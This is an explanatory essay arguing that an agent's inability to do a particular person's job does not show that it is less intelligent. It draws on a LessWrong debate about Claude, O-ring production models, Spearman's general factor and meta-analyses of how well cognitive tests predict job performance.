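# Comparing intelligence across different competence profiles, and why the ability to do someone's job does not settle who is smarter

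## What does it mean to call one agent smarter than another?

Comparing the intelligence of two agents is easy when one does everything better, but hard when each does some things better than the other. (An agent is anything that takes on tasks, whether a person, an animal or a computer program.) Psychologists faced this problem long ago when comparing people with different schooling and talents. It has become more pressing since companies began to sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write working software yet fail at things most people find simple. People who doubt that such a system is as smart as a human often argue that it cannot do their job.

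In a discussion on the web forum LessWrong in late December 2025, a software developer disputed a post's claim that a weak form of superintelligence, meaning intelligence above the human level, had already arrived. The developer granted that Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's AI model, was probably better than they were at a great many things, but wrote that it could do perhaps half of their job and none of the other half. They added that it could barely run a vending machine, referring to a trial in which Anthropic had put Claude in charge of one.

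Another reader replied that a second round of the vending trial had gone better. This reader also thought that even a fairly strong general AI would struggle with many tasks at present, because people had given it few of the accommodations and little of the training that a human would get. The developer agreed that the second round was an improvement but did not change their mind about the rest. They said their own job came with few aids except those they set up themselves, and they considered managing without much help a key part of general intelligence.

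Another commenter started from a definition of superintelligence as a system vastly more capable than the best humans at essentially all important cognitive tasks. Such a system could easily do the commenter's job, which AI at the time could not.

Stronger models have come out since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), from September, reports that a tester moved 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, work that the company says would have taken a team of engineers weeks. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that those models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it out so that a computer can check every step. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new model for the hardest projects; Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2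 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives its release date as November 17. These are companies describing their own products, and none of the announcements shows whether a model can now do the missing half of one developer's job. The developer's estimate may well be out of date, but anyone can still make the same inference about a newer model as long as it cannot do some part of their work.

### The job test

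The job test is the inference from "this agent cannot do that person's whole job" to "this agent is less intelligent than that person". Neither commenter stated it, and both were arguing more about what deserves the word "superintelligence" than about how their own intelligence compares with Claude's. But a remark about one's job counts against the claim that AI is as smart as a human only if it relies on something like this inference.

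Let A be the AI system and B the person. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Failure: A cannot do the whole of B's job.
- Bridge: if A were at least as intelligent as B, A could do the whole of B's job.
- Ranking: of any two agents, one is at least as intelligent as the other.
- Conclusion: A is less intelligent than B.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all three premises must accept the conclusion. Here, A ≥ B means "A is at least as intelligent as B". The failure and bridge premises together imply that A ≥ B is false. The ranking premise implies that at least one of A ≥ B and B ≥ A is true, so B ≥ A must be true. Since A ≥ B is false, this means that A is less intelligent than B.

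People who use the job test rarely mention the premise that A and B can be ranked, perhaps because it seems too obvious to state. Without it, they can conclude only that A is not at least as smart as B, which would also be true if the two could not be ranked.

Two words in the failure premise, "whole" and "cannot", are imprecise. An agent fails to do the whole job whether it can do only half of it or everything except one duty. "Cannot" can refer to an agent's current abilities or to what it could do with help. The developer was talking about what Claude could do as it stood that December, while the reader who brought up accommodations and training was thinking of what a system might do with the help a new employee gets. Each reading needs its own bridge premise, because saying that an equally intelligent agent could do the job immediately is different from saying that it could learn to do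 it.

### Tasks, jobs and competence profiles

A task is a single piece of work with its own standard of success, which can be simple enough to apply without a theory of intelligence. *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* describes asking Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, for a text of exactly 269 words. The model wrote 401, so it failed the task.

A job combines tasks, responsibilities and conditions that an employer or client expects one worker to meet. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* distinguishes jobs from tasks in its subtitle, which says that passing the bar does not make AI a lawyer. The bar exam is a set of tasks, each of which a candidate can pass or fail at a desk. A lawyer also has to notice which of a client's problems is most urgent, keep several cases moving at once, hold a licence and answer for mistakes. Some of these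 demands are further tasks, but others, such as the licence, are conditions on who may do the work, which an exam score cannot satisfy.

A competence profile describes how well an agent does each of many kinds of task. The Gemini example shows part of one. The model that missed the word count by 132 could write computer code and use dozens of languages, and the writer expected to lose to it at GeoGuessr, a game of working out where a photograph was taken. But it was poor at Pokémon, a video game that children finish. Observers call this unevenness jaggedness when it surprises people who judge difficulty by human standards. Newer models will have different strengths and weaknesses, so these particular failures will soon be out of date.

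The essay *intelligence is jagged* argues from such cases that it is wrong to picture a human with one IQ and a language model with another, because comparing them takes many more dimensions than one. A competence profile lists those dimensions separately and leaves open whether they can be combined into a single figure.

A profile records skill, which is what an agent can do now, after whatever training it has had. Learning ability is how efficiently an agent gains new skills from a given amount of experience. Agents with very different learning abilities can be equally skilled. For example, two people can get the same mark on a vocabulary test, one because she works out the meaning of a new word the first time she meets it, and the other because he has read for three hours a day since childhood.

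Much of the argument about current AI concerns the gap between having skills and being able to learn new ones. Patel (2025), in *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*, described a supply chain of companies that build environments in which AI models practice skills such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel took this as a sign that AI companies do not expect their models to learn on the job as people do anytime soon, since they would then have less need to build in each skill beforehand. The evidence is indirect, since a company might train a skill in advance merely because teaching it once costs less than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Whatever the companies' motives, the number of skills a model has does not by itself show how quickly it will learn the next one.

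The table illustrates the last definition with two fictional people, Ana and Ben. Ana is sixty and has practised all four tasks for decades, while Ben is twenty-five. Scores run from 0 to 10, and 4 is just good enough to be useful.

| Task | Ana's score today | Ben's score today | Hours Ana needed to reach 4 | Hours Ben needed to reach 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter from Spanish | 8 | 5 | 300 | 150 |
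| Repairing bicycle brakes | 7 | 4 | 40 | 20 |
| Keeping a shop's accounts | 6 | 4 | 80 | 40 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 5 | 9 | 10 | 5 |

One agent dominates another when it is at least as good at every task considered and better at one or more. Two agents have crossing profiles when neither dominates the other. Ana and Ben have crossing profiles on today's scores, because Ana is better at translation, brakes and accounts, and Ben is better at puzzles. If the puzzles were left out, Ana would dominate Ben, so a claim of dominance needs to specify which tasks it covers. The LessWrong commenter's definition of superintelligence comes close to a claim of dominance over the best humans at "essentially all important cognitive tasks".

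### Three meanings of "smarter"

In ordinary speech, knowing a lot is not the same as being smart. The essay *Infinite midwit* calls today's AI "always available and very knowledgeable", but answers yes and no to whether it is smart. Someone who meant only "has more skills" by "smart" would simply have answered yes. People use "smart" in at least three senses, and the comparison between Ana and Ben comes out differently under each.

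"Smarter" can mean better at more tasks. Ana wins by that measure, three tasks to one, but the count depends on how the tasks are divided. If the tester had listed number, word and spatial puzzles separately, and Ben were ahead at all of them, the result would be three to three. The original poster in the LessWrong thread preferred to judge a mind more by its weakest points than by its best speciality. Ana is still ahead on that rule, because her lowest score is 5 and Ben's is 4. Ben would win if we compared their best scores, with 9 against 8.

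"Smarter" can also mean quicker to learn new tasks. By this measure, Ben is smarter than Ana. He reached a useful standard in half the hours she needed at every task in the table, including the three at which she is now much better. Their current scores don't show this difference. But the hours cover only four tasks that both have already learned, so calling Ben the quicker learner in general assumes that the pattern would hold for a fifth that neither has tried.

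The word can also refer to a general trait behind performance, which agents have to different degrees and which helps with many kinds of tasks. Among humans, the best-known candidate is the general factor, or g, a statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. Testers can't observe such a trait directly, so they estimate it from performance and give more weight to the tasks that track it more closely. Suppose that logic puzzles deserve double weight for this reason. Ana's total is then 8 + 7 + 6 + (2 × 5) = 31 and Ben's is 5 + 4 + 4 + (2 × 9) = 31, so they tie.

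Ana and Ben have the same estimated score, but they may not have the same amount of the trait. If decades of practice have raised Ana's scores, Ben may have more of the trait than his 31 suggests. A tester who knew about the hours of practice could correct for them and would then probably put Ben ahead, while a tester who knew only today's scores would have no reason to.

So we can conclude that Ana is smarter, that Ben is smarter, or that they are equal. The arithmetic is correct in each case, and more facts about Ana and Ben would not settle which answer is right until the person asking says what they mean by "smarter".

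The participants in the LessWrong exchange switch between these meanings without saying so. The developer was comparing tasks when they conceded that Claude was better at many things. The reply about accommodations and training was partly about what a system could do with the right preparation, which is closer to learning ability. The developer then wrote that Opus 4.5 was a very large piece of a general intelligence with some critical parts still missing, which sounds more like a judgement about what underlies performance. Both participants could have been right about the vending machine and still disagreed about whether Claude was smart.

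The job test is ambiguous in the same way, because "intelligent" appears in its bridge premise, its ranking premise and its conclusion, and must mean the same thing in all three. Once that meaning is fixed, two questions remain. The first is whether a job fairly measures the intelligence of someone who does not hold it, which the bridge premise depends on. The second is whether there is any single measure of intelligence on which two agents with crossing profiles would each have a place, as the ranking premise assumes. Answering one question does not settle the other. Jobs could be a poor measure of an intelligence that does have a single scale, just as a faulty thermometer can misread a real temperature. Jobs could also measure something real and useful even if no single scale covers everything people mean by "smart".

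## Why does failing at someone else's job not show lower intelligence?

A surgeon who reads only English cannot translate Japanese contracts, and a translator with no surgical training cannot operate. If failing at someone else's job showed lower intelligence, each of them would be less intelligent than the other, which is impossible.

Nobody doubts that each person fails at the other's job. The bridge premise, applied to both failures, implies that neither person is at least as intelligent as the other. But according to the ranking premise, one of them must be. The job test is valid, so at least one of its premises must be false. Anyone who accepts the failures must either reject the ranking premise or reject the bridge premise for at least one of the two jobs.

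Giving up the ranking premise removes the contradiction but does not save the job test, which needs that premise to reach its conclusion.

A defender of the test could instead apply the bridge premise to surgery but not to translation, on the grounds that surgery takes more intelligence. This is consistent, but the defender then has to know how much intelligence each job takes before applying the test. A software developer who used the test against an AI system would have to show that the bridge premise holds for software development. So the symmetry argument refutes the general rule, though failing at some jobs may still reveal something about a person.

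If failing at a job showed lower intelligence, the test would have to work in both directions, even if it applied only to comparisons between AI systems and people. *intelligence is jagged* notes that people who hear that ChatGPT is smart tend to reply "It can't even do X!", and that anyone can turn this reply around. Its example is that no person can write JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, fast enough to answer another program's requests. Similarly, if a company wanted one worker to answer five hundred customers at once, in thirty languages, without breaks, no human could do the job, but a chatbot might. The test would then rank every human as less intelligent than the chatbot, which few people who use the test would accept.

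Employers design jobs around the workers they can hire, so it is fair to count this as a job even though no employer would expect one person to do it. *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)*, a forum post about large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), argues that societies have "human-shaped roles" because, until recently, employers could hire only humans. It warns that when an LLM fails in such a role, we should not immediately conclude that it lacks some core of generality. Even a human-shaped role suits only some humans. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that people differ so much in their ability to do any given type of cognitive work that there is no single "human level" to compare a machine with.

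### What jobs demand besides intelligence

If the surgeon's licence expires, she can no longer do her job, although her mind has not changed. A job has many requirements besides intelligence, and an agent that lacks any one of them fails, however intelligent it is.

The most obvious reason is that people train for different jobs. A surgeon spends years learning to operate, while a translator spends years learning Japanese. Neither could have used the same hours for both, so what each can do depends partly on how they used their time.

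Some of what a worker knows is useful only to one employer. An excellent hospital manager who moves to another hospital does not know which supplier delivers late or whose signature a purchase needs. Employers also want different mixtures of the same skills. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) describes a family of economic models in which each worker has several skills and each firm combines them with its own weights. In such a model, someone with the same skills can be a strong candidate at one firm and a weak one at another.

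Many jobs also need a body. A surgeon who develops a tremor has to stop operating, even if she can diagnose patients as well as before. A computer program has no hands unless someone connects it to a robot.

Someone may also fail at a job because they lack access, meaning permission to use the records, accounts and buildings it involves. The Argument gives the example of a scheduler in a doctor's office. Replacing the scheduler with an AI system would not necessarily speed up the permissions that HIPAA, an American law on health information, requires for handling patients' files. A highly intelligent temporary worker would have much the same problem if they had no password.

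A job can also require other people's trust. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* points out that an AI system might acquire the skills for a job and still not get it, because people may prefer to talk to a human therapist or to know that a human sang a song. Getting better at therapy would not help the system with clients who want a human.

Who does a job can depend on factors other than ability. *A Taxonomy of Jobs Deeply Resistant to TAI Automation* assumes AI systems that outperform humans in all cognitive and physical labour, then examines which jobs people would keep. It excludes jobs that would stay human only because human labour was cheaper. If any jobs remain, the reason cannot be that the AI is worse at the work.

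These requirements are partly related to intelligence. A quick learner needs less training, and people trust a colleague partly because her past judgements turned out well. But if we know only that an agent cannot do a job, we do not know which requirement it failed to meet.

### One failed task is enough

"He can do the job" means that he can do every necessary task and meets the conditions on who may do the work. An agent that is excellent at nineteen of twenty necessary tasks but fails the twentieth cannot do the job, and neither can an agent that fails all twenty. The premise that an agent fails at the job is therefore true of both.

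Economists have a model with this structure, which they call O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025), which draws the model from Michael Kremer's work of 1993, gives the condition as "The project succeeds only if all tasks succeed." If the tasks succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance of completing the whole job is the product of the chances for each task:

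P(job) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₀

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time at each of 20 tasks completes all of them about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per task, the figure is 82%. To complete the whole job 95% of the time, the agent would need to succeed at each task about 99.7% of the time. Small differences in reliability on each task therefore make a large difference to whether an agent can hold a job.

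An agent who is better at most tasks can also be worse at a particular job. Suppose Cora is nearly perfect at nineteen tasks and poor at one, while Dan is fairly good at all twenty. Dan could outperform Cora in a job that depends on the task she is poor at.

| | Cora | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each of the first 19 tasks | 99.9% | 96% |
| Success rate on the 20th task | 20% | 96% |
| Average success rate | 95.9% | 96.0% |
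| Chance of completing all 20 tasks | 20% | 44% |
| Chance of completing the first 19 tasks | 98% | 46% |

Cora and Dan have almost the same average, and Cora is better at nineteen of the twenty tasks, but Dan completes the whole job more than twice as often. If the employer gives the twentieth task to someone else, Cora becomes a much better choice than Dan, even though her abilities haven't changed.

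Employers do redraw jobs in this way. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a 2026 theory of AI automation, describes firms as choosing how many tasks, and which ones, to bundle into one worker's role. How easily a firm can move a task depends on how it is connected to the others. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) cites a finding by Garicano, Li and Wu that when tasks form a weak bundle, AI can take over one of them and leave a narrower human job. When the tasks depend strongly on one another, the existing bundle can stay together.

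*On Jaggedness* (2026) uses the O-ring model to work out what a firm gains by dividing a job between a human and an AI system. If separating the tasks is cheap enough, the firm gives each task to whichever of the two does it better, and output is the product of the better scores. With Cora on the first nineteen tasks and Dan on the last, the chance of success rises to 94%. But *On Jaggedness* also notes that some messy jobs are hard to separate, so the firm can only hand over whole groups of tasks. Giving an agent a mix of its best and worst tasks may then be of little use to the firm, even if the agent does most of them superbly.

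Multiplying the success rates of twenty tasks assumes that failures are independent. If a worker's failures all fall on the same bad days, 95% reliability on each task can mean 95% reliability on the whole job. If no two tasks ever fail together, at least one of the twenty can fail every time. An agent that notices every mistake and gets one independent second attempt raises its success rate per task from 95% to 99.75%, and its chance of completing all twenty from 36% to 95%.

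Tasks can also depend on one another through their order. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) criticises measures that estimate how far AI threatens a job by rating each task separately and adding up the ratings. AI may take over a run of neighbouring steps, so the order of the tasks matters as well as how well AI can do each one in isolation. The same caution applies to the table, since Cora's work on the first nineteen tasks might suffer if she had to wait for someone else to finish the twentieth.

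### The square peg and the round hole

English speakers call a person in an unsuitable position a square peg in a round hole. The image goes back to Sydney Smith, an English clergyman and essayist who lectured on moral philosophy at the Royal Institution in London between 1804 and 1806. In a lecture on the conduct of the understanding, he advised his listeners to find out what their minds were good and bad at. He compared the parts people play in life to holes of different shapes in a table, and the people to bits of wood cut in similar shapes. He said we generally find that "the triangular person has got into the square hole", the oblong person into the triangular hole, and that the square person has squeezed into the round one.

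Smith was describing bad matches between people and positions. He thought most people could have done something else better than what they did, and he blamed chance and the difficulty of judging minds. He did not suggest that round people were cleverer than square ones. In an early use of "peg" in this metaphor, from 1837, the journalist Albany Fonblanque called the politician Sir Robert Peel a round peg in a square hole and his colleague Lord Lyndhurst a square peg in a round one.

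*The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a sketch by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which a circle represents human capability, including everything a human job entails. AI starts as a small blob inside the circle and grows until it covers the whole circle. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, redrew the blob as a star whose points get longer as models improve, while deep gaps remain between them. In his final version, the human shape is also a star. Drawing human ability as a circle makes any difference from it look like a defect in the AI.

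*Infinite midwit* instead describes a gap at the centre of AI's capabilities that is as big as it was in 2022. Its author writes that they know this only because "that hole is where I live". They may well be right about the gap, but someone who looks at AI from inside one line of work is better placed to notice what it lacks there than to judge how much it can do elsewhere.

An agent has to meet all of a job's demands, so to apply the image to the job test, we replace the peg that fits into a hole with a plate that has to cover it. Each point in the hole stands for something the job demands, and each point on the plate stands for something the agent can do. Let the hole be a circle of radius 1, with an area of π, or about 3.14.

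A square plate with sides of 1.9 has an area of 3.61, which is larger than the hole's. But when the plate is centred over the hole, its edges are only 0.95 from the centre, so it leaves a thin gap on each of the four sides. A plate with sides of 1.5 has an area of 2.25, which is smaller than the hole's, and it leaves gaps too. So someone who learns only that a square plate failed to cover the hole cannot tell whether the plate's area was larger or smaller than the hole's.

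We can also reverse the test, as with the surgeon and the translator, by trying to cover the squares with a round disc the size of the hole. The corners of the larger square are 1.34 from its centre and those of the smaller square are 1.06, so both squares stick out beyond the disc, which has a radius of 1. As with crossing profiles, neither shape covers the other when the square's sides are between about 1.41 and 2. The square has the smaller area if its sides are below 1.77 and the larger area if they are above it.

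The two squares also fail by very different amounts. The larger covers about 97% of the hole and the smaller about 71%, but "it does not cover the hole" is true of both. To cover the whole hole, a square would need sides of at least 2 and therefore an area of at least 4, which is 27% more than the hole's.

AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, likewise points out that if "human-level" means at least as good as a human at every mental skill, the first human-level machine will in practice be much better than a human at many of them. It also considers a looser meaning, on which a human-level machine is competitive with a human overall but has some superhuman talents and lacks some skills. However, "competitive" is hard to define. AI Impacts notes that if it means a company would pay more for the machine than for a person, a microscope might already count as superhuman.

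The image of a square peg in a round hole is misleading. A square peg fails to enter because it is too big at the corners, whereas an agent that cannot do a job usually lacks something the job requires. Employers do sometimes reject people as overqualified, but generally because they expect them to leave, not because too much skill makes the work impossible. It is therefore better to ask whether an agent's abilities cover the job's requirements than whether the agent fits the job.

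Area also counts every point equally. The 3% of the hole that the larger plate misses could correspond to a trivial duty or to the one the employer needs most, and weighting the points differently could change which shape counts as larger. We can say which plate is larger only because plates have areas, and two competence profiles may have no comparable measure of total size. The geometry therefore shows only that, even if such a measure exists, we can't tell who has more of it from a failure to cover a job.

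Agents can also learn, whereas a wooden shape will always leave the same gaps. The translator, for example, could in principle train as a surgeon.

### Three objections

The symmetry argument concerns agents that fail at particular jobs. An agent that fails at nearly every job looks less like a capable worker in the wrong position, and it is reasonable to treat its record as evidence of lower intelligence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often an intelligent agent would also fail. Most adults without preparation would fail at a randomly chosen skilled job.

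Suppose, for illustration, that an agent at least as intelligent as a typical adult would fail 90% of such jobs and a less intelligent agent would fail 99%. A single failure is then only 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 times as likely for the less intelligent agent, but twenty independent failures are 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as likely. Many failures can therefore add up to real evidence of lower intelligence even when each one is weak evidence.

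Twenty failures may have one cause, so we have to find out why they happened before counting them. A system without hands will fail at every job that needs hands, so we learn nothing from its twentieth failure at manual work that we didn't learn from the first. The same is true if it fails at twenty office jobs because nobody has given it access to the files.

In a discussion under *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)*, one commenter made a strong version of this objection by proposing a test that does not depend on how people have organised jobs, which was to build a one-gigawatt power plant. The commenter argued that humans can do this without LLMs, but LLMs could not do it without humans, even with robotic bodies. Another participant accepted some difference in generality, but thought it would look much less severe if people had spent as long building tools and institutions for LLMs as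 they have for themselves. This participant estimated that humans had had millennia of such support and LLM agents perhaps two years.

That reply explains part of the difference. No single human could build a power plant either, so the test compares a civilisation with a group of programs. But the second participant also listed the ways the LLMs of the time would fail: they saw poorly, did not make good use of new tools, did not build tools for repetitive work, and kept trying the same ineffective thing. Poor vision is a bit like a missing sense, but repeating a failed attempt without noticing is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a lack of intelligence. If an agent failed at most jobs for that reason, we would have good grounds to think it unintelligent. Better supporting software might reduce these faults, as the participant expected, but we would then be judging a different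 system.

Counting the jobs that AI does not hold is much weaker evidence, because a system that nobody has tried in a job has not failed at it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability, would leave most jobs unautomated because automating them is not worth the trouble.

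An agent may also be unable to do a job only because it has never learned it. We learn more from its failure if it has had the training, tools and access that a new employee gets. The bridge premise then becomes "if A were at least as intelligent as B, A could learn B's job from the training B had." This is more plausible than the original premise, and the surgeon and the translator are no longer an immediate counterexample, since each might have been able to learn the other's job.

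*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives "learning the ropes at a new job" as an example of sample efficiency, the ability to learn from little experience. Its other examples include learning to drive in a few dozen hours and finding the key trick to a difficult mathematical problem. It notes that some people think true intelligence is more or less the same thing as sample efficiency. The AI researcher François Chollet has built a formal definition of intelligence around learning efficiency. But *35 Thoughts* also questions whether all these examples involve the same skill. If they do not, failing to learn one job may show only that an agent is bad at one kind of learning.

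The revised bridge premise can lead to the same contradiction. Suppose the surgeon studies Japanese for as long as the translator did and still cannot follow a contract, while the translator completes surgical training and still cannot operate safely. Each has failed to learn the other's job, so the premise would make each less intelligent than the other, and it therefore cannot hold for every job. Failing to learn a job is better evidence of lower intelligence than being unable to do it without training, but it does not prove lower intelligence in every case.

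Equal training is also hard to arrange between a person and an AI system. A new employee has at least two decades of experience of the world, while a language model has been trained on more text than anyone could read. A system that keeps no memory between sessions might have to relearn an office's rules every morning. That would be a serious weakness in its ability to learn, but it would not show much about how well it reasons during the day.

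Success at a job can likewise mislead us about learning. According to the discussion of *Humans Are Spiky (In an LLM World)*, sample efficiency matters less if a developer can train a system once for each task and then copy it wherever it is needed. An employer might be satisfied with the result even if the training took far more experience than any human would need.

The remaining objection is that a job takes more than the ability to do its separate tasks. Someone also has to plan the work, notice when circumstances change and fit the parts together, and these abilities are surely part of intelligence. The Argument describes a lawyer who is ready to settle a dispute between siblings over a trust when the client suddenly decides to go to court. The lawyer then has to change strategy while still looking after the client and the firm's income. An AI system that could draft every document in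 the case might still be unable to do this.

This is a good reason to look at whole jobs as well as exam questions. If a system cannot do a job because it cannot plan, its failure does count against its intelligence. But planning is one ability among several, and an agent that is worse at planning may be better at another ability that belongs to intelligence, in which case neither agent is better at all of them. Failing at the job also does not establish that an inability to plan is the cause.

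The reliability calculation offers one way to check. Suppose an agent succeeds 99% of the time at each of twenty tasks when someone sets them one by one. If it did equally well on the job, it would complete the whole job 82% of the time if its failures were independent, and 80% of the time in the worst case, where no two failures coincided. If it manages only 40%, it must be doing some of the tasks worse on the job than it did separately. An employer could then give it a ready-made plan. If the result improves, poor planning was probably part of the problem. If the result improves only when the agent gets a password to the client files, the problem was access.

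## What do jobs reveal about intelligence among humans?

Most people would guess that a physicist would do better on an intelligence test than someone who packs boxes for a living, if they knew nothing else about the two. They would usually be right, even if the physicist were hopeless at packing boxes. The guess works because people who are good at one mental task tend to be better than average at others, a fact missing from the symmetry argument.

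### The general factor

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's performance in several school subjects and found positive correlations between all of them. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 a child's score in one subject doesn't help predict their score in the other. Classics and French correlated at .83, and even mathematics and telling musical notes apart correlated at .45. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in so many sets of mental tests that it is one of the best-replicated results in psychology.

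Spearman's explanation was that every score depends partly on a general ability, g, which all the tests share, and partly on an ability specific to that test. If we measure scores by how far they are from the average, a person's score on test i is

scoreᵢ = λᵢ × g + sᵢ

where sᵢ is the specific part and λᵢ, the test's loading, is the correlation between the test and g. If the specific parts have nothing to do with one another, two tests correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

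rᵢⱼ = λᵢ × λⱼ

A statistician extracts the factor by finding the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. In Spearman's data, the loadings are .96 for classics, .88 for French, .67 for telling notes apart and .65 for music. Their products give predicted correlations of about .84 between classics and French (the observed value was .83) and .43 between the two musical measures (observed, .40).

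The square of a loading is the share of the variance in people's scores that g accounts for. That share is 92% for classics but only 42% for music. When a Scottish sample took the eleven parts of a standard adult intelligence test, the loadings ranged from .83 for vocabulary to .48 for a speed test with symbols, and g accounted for an average of 48% of the variance. In most sets of tests, it accounts for 40% to 50%.

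A single factor rarely reproduces all the correlations. For example, scores for vocabulary and paragraph comprehension correlate more strongly than their loadings on g predict. Psychologists therefore usually add narrower factors, such as verbal ability, below the general one.

Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, accepted Spearman's data but showed that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. He proposed that the mind consists of many small, independent units and that each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they happen to use some of the same units.

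Suppose there are 1,000 units and each test uses 500 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 250 units, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about .5. More generally, if one test uses a fraction p of the units and another a fraction q, their correlation will be about √p × √q, which has the same form as Spearman's product of loadings. A statistician analysing these scores would find a general factor that explained half the variance, although nobody in the example has a general ability.

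So the correlations alone cannot show whether g is a single thing in the mind or a summary of many overlapping things. The difference may not matter for a rough ranking of people. A high g score means that someone does better than most people across the tests, whether because of one strong general ability or many strong smaller ones. But the score only compares that person with others in the same population and, unlike weight, is not an amount that can be measured in one person alone.

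The ranking also leaves out each person's own strengths and weaknesses. For example, a woman whose g is one standard deviation above average is ahead of about 84% of people, which corresponds to an IQ of 115. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and IQ tests set it at 15 points and the average at 100. On a test with a loading of .7, her expected score is 0.7 standard deviations above average, but what is specific to the test can outweigh that, and she has about a 16% chance of scoring below average. If she takes eleven such tests and the specific parts are independent, she has an 86% chance of being below average on at least one. We can't tell from her g score which one, and it might measure the ability that a particular job needs most.

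### How well test scores predict job performance

If g helps with many kinds of task, it should also help people do their jobs. The best-known estimate of how much it helps comes from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which put the correlation between cognitive test scores and job performance at .51. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* reports more than 6,500 citations of the summary.

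Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-examined how researchers had calculated such figures. The .51 came from Hunter's earlier work on a test that the US Employment Service had tried out in hundreds of studies. The studies he used had an average correlation of .28, which two corrections raised to .51.

The first correction was for unreliable measures of performance. Most studies relied on supervisors' ratings, and two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Hunter assumed that their ratings would correlate at .60. Dividing .28 by the square root of .60 gives .36, an estimate of how well test scores would predict a perfectly accurate rating.

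The second correction was for range restriction. An employer wants to know how well a test predicts performance among all applicants, but can rate only the people it hires. If it hired only high scorers, their scores would be close together and would predict little about who did better, even if the test was good at telling strong applicants from weak ones. Researchers correct for this by comparing the spread of scores among workers with the spread among applicants. Hunter took the workers' spread to be 67% of the applicants', which raised the correlation from .36 to .51.

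But Hunter had no scores for the applicants, so he used the spread of scores among workers from many different jobs combined. This made the correction too large, because people who apply for the same job usually differ less than the whole workforce does. The employers also had not used the test scores to choose their workers. About 80% of the studies tested people who were already in the job, and in the rest the employers never saw the results. Hiring could therefore narrow the range of scores only indirectly, through an interview or some other method that tended to favour the same people as the test.

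Sackett and colleagues calculated that this indirect effect is small. If an employer takes the best 30% of applicants using a method that correlates at .50 with the test, which is about as high as they found for other common methods, the spread of test scores among workers is still 90% of the spread among applicants. For it to fall to 67%, almost all the employers would have had to be very selective and use a method that correlated at .80 or more with the test. In 264 later studies of the same test, the spread among workers was 94% of the spread among applicants. At 94%, Hunter's second correction would have raised .36 only to about .38.

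Their estimate is .31. Dropping the correction for range restriction lowers the figure from .51 to .36, and using more data lowers it to .31. Hunter's figure covered only jobs of medium complexity, while the new one covers jobs of all kinds and includes the later American studies and two sets of European ones.

Other personnel psychologists replied that the new estimate was too low because it made no correction for range restriction and ignored how complex each job was. Sackett and colleagues accept that leaving out the range restriction correction may give a slight underestimate, but they prefer that to a large overestimate. They estimate that the right correction for studies of existing workers is rarely above 10%, which would raise .31 only to .34. As for complexity, if intelligence matters more in complex jobs, a single average over all jobs will be too low for complex jobs and too high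 for simple ones.

The estimate has since fallen further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. The average correlation was .16 before corrections and .22 after.

Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in job performance that test scores account for. The last column of the table gives the chance that, of two randomly chosen workers in the same job, the one with the higher score also performs better, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve. With a useless test, the chance would be 50%.

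| Estimate | Correlation | Share of variance in performance | Chance that the higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | .51 | 26% | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues | .31 | 10% | 60% |
| *A Contemporary Look* | .22 | 5% | 57% |

On any of these estimates, the more intelligent of two workers is more likely to be better at the job, but most of the difference in their performance comes from other factors. The same holds in reverse, so knowing that one accountant is better at the job than another is only a slight reason to think she is more intelligent.

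### Test scores by occupation

These studies compare people who do the same job. We may learn more about someone's intelligence from which job they have, since universities and employers choose people partly by their schoolwork and test results.

*(Not just) Intelligence stratifies the occupational hierarchy* (Wolfram, 2023) estimates average intelligence in 360 occupations, using a large British survey in which people took five short tests of memory, reasoning, arithmetic and verbal fluency. Wolfram extracted a general factor from the scores and put it on the IQ scale. Physical scientists had the highest average, at 114, and people who pack, bottle and can goods had the lowest, at 87.

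In Wolfram's sample, differences between occupations made up 24.1% of the variation in scores, and the rest was between people in the same occupation. Earlier estimates range from 51% among white American soldiers in the Second World War to 18% in a survey of people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. The sociologist Robert Hauser got 19 to 22% from the Wisconsin survey, depending on when in their careers he looked at people's jobs. Neither the soldiers nor the Wisconsin graduates were typical of the working population. Wolfram's sample is more representative, and its result is close to most of the recent estimates.

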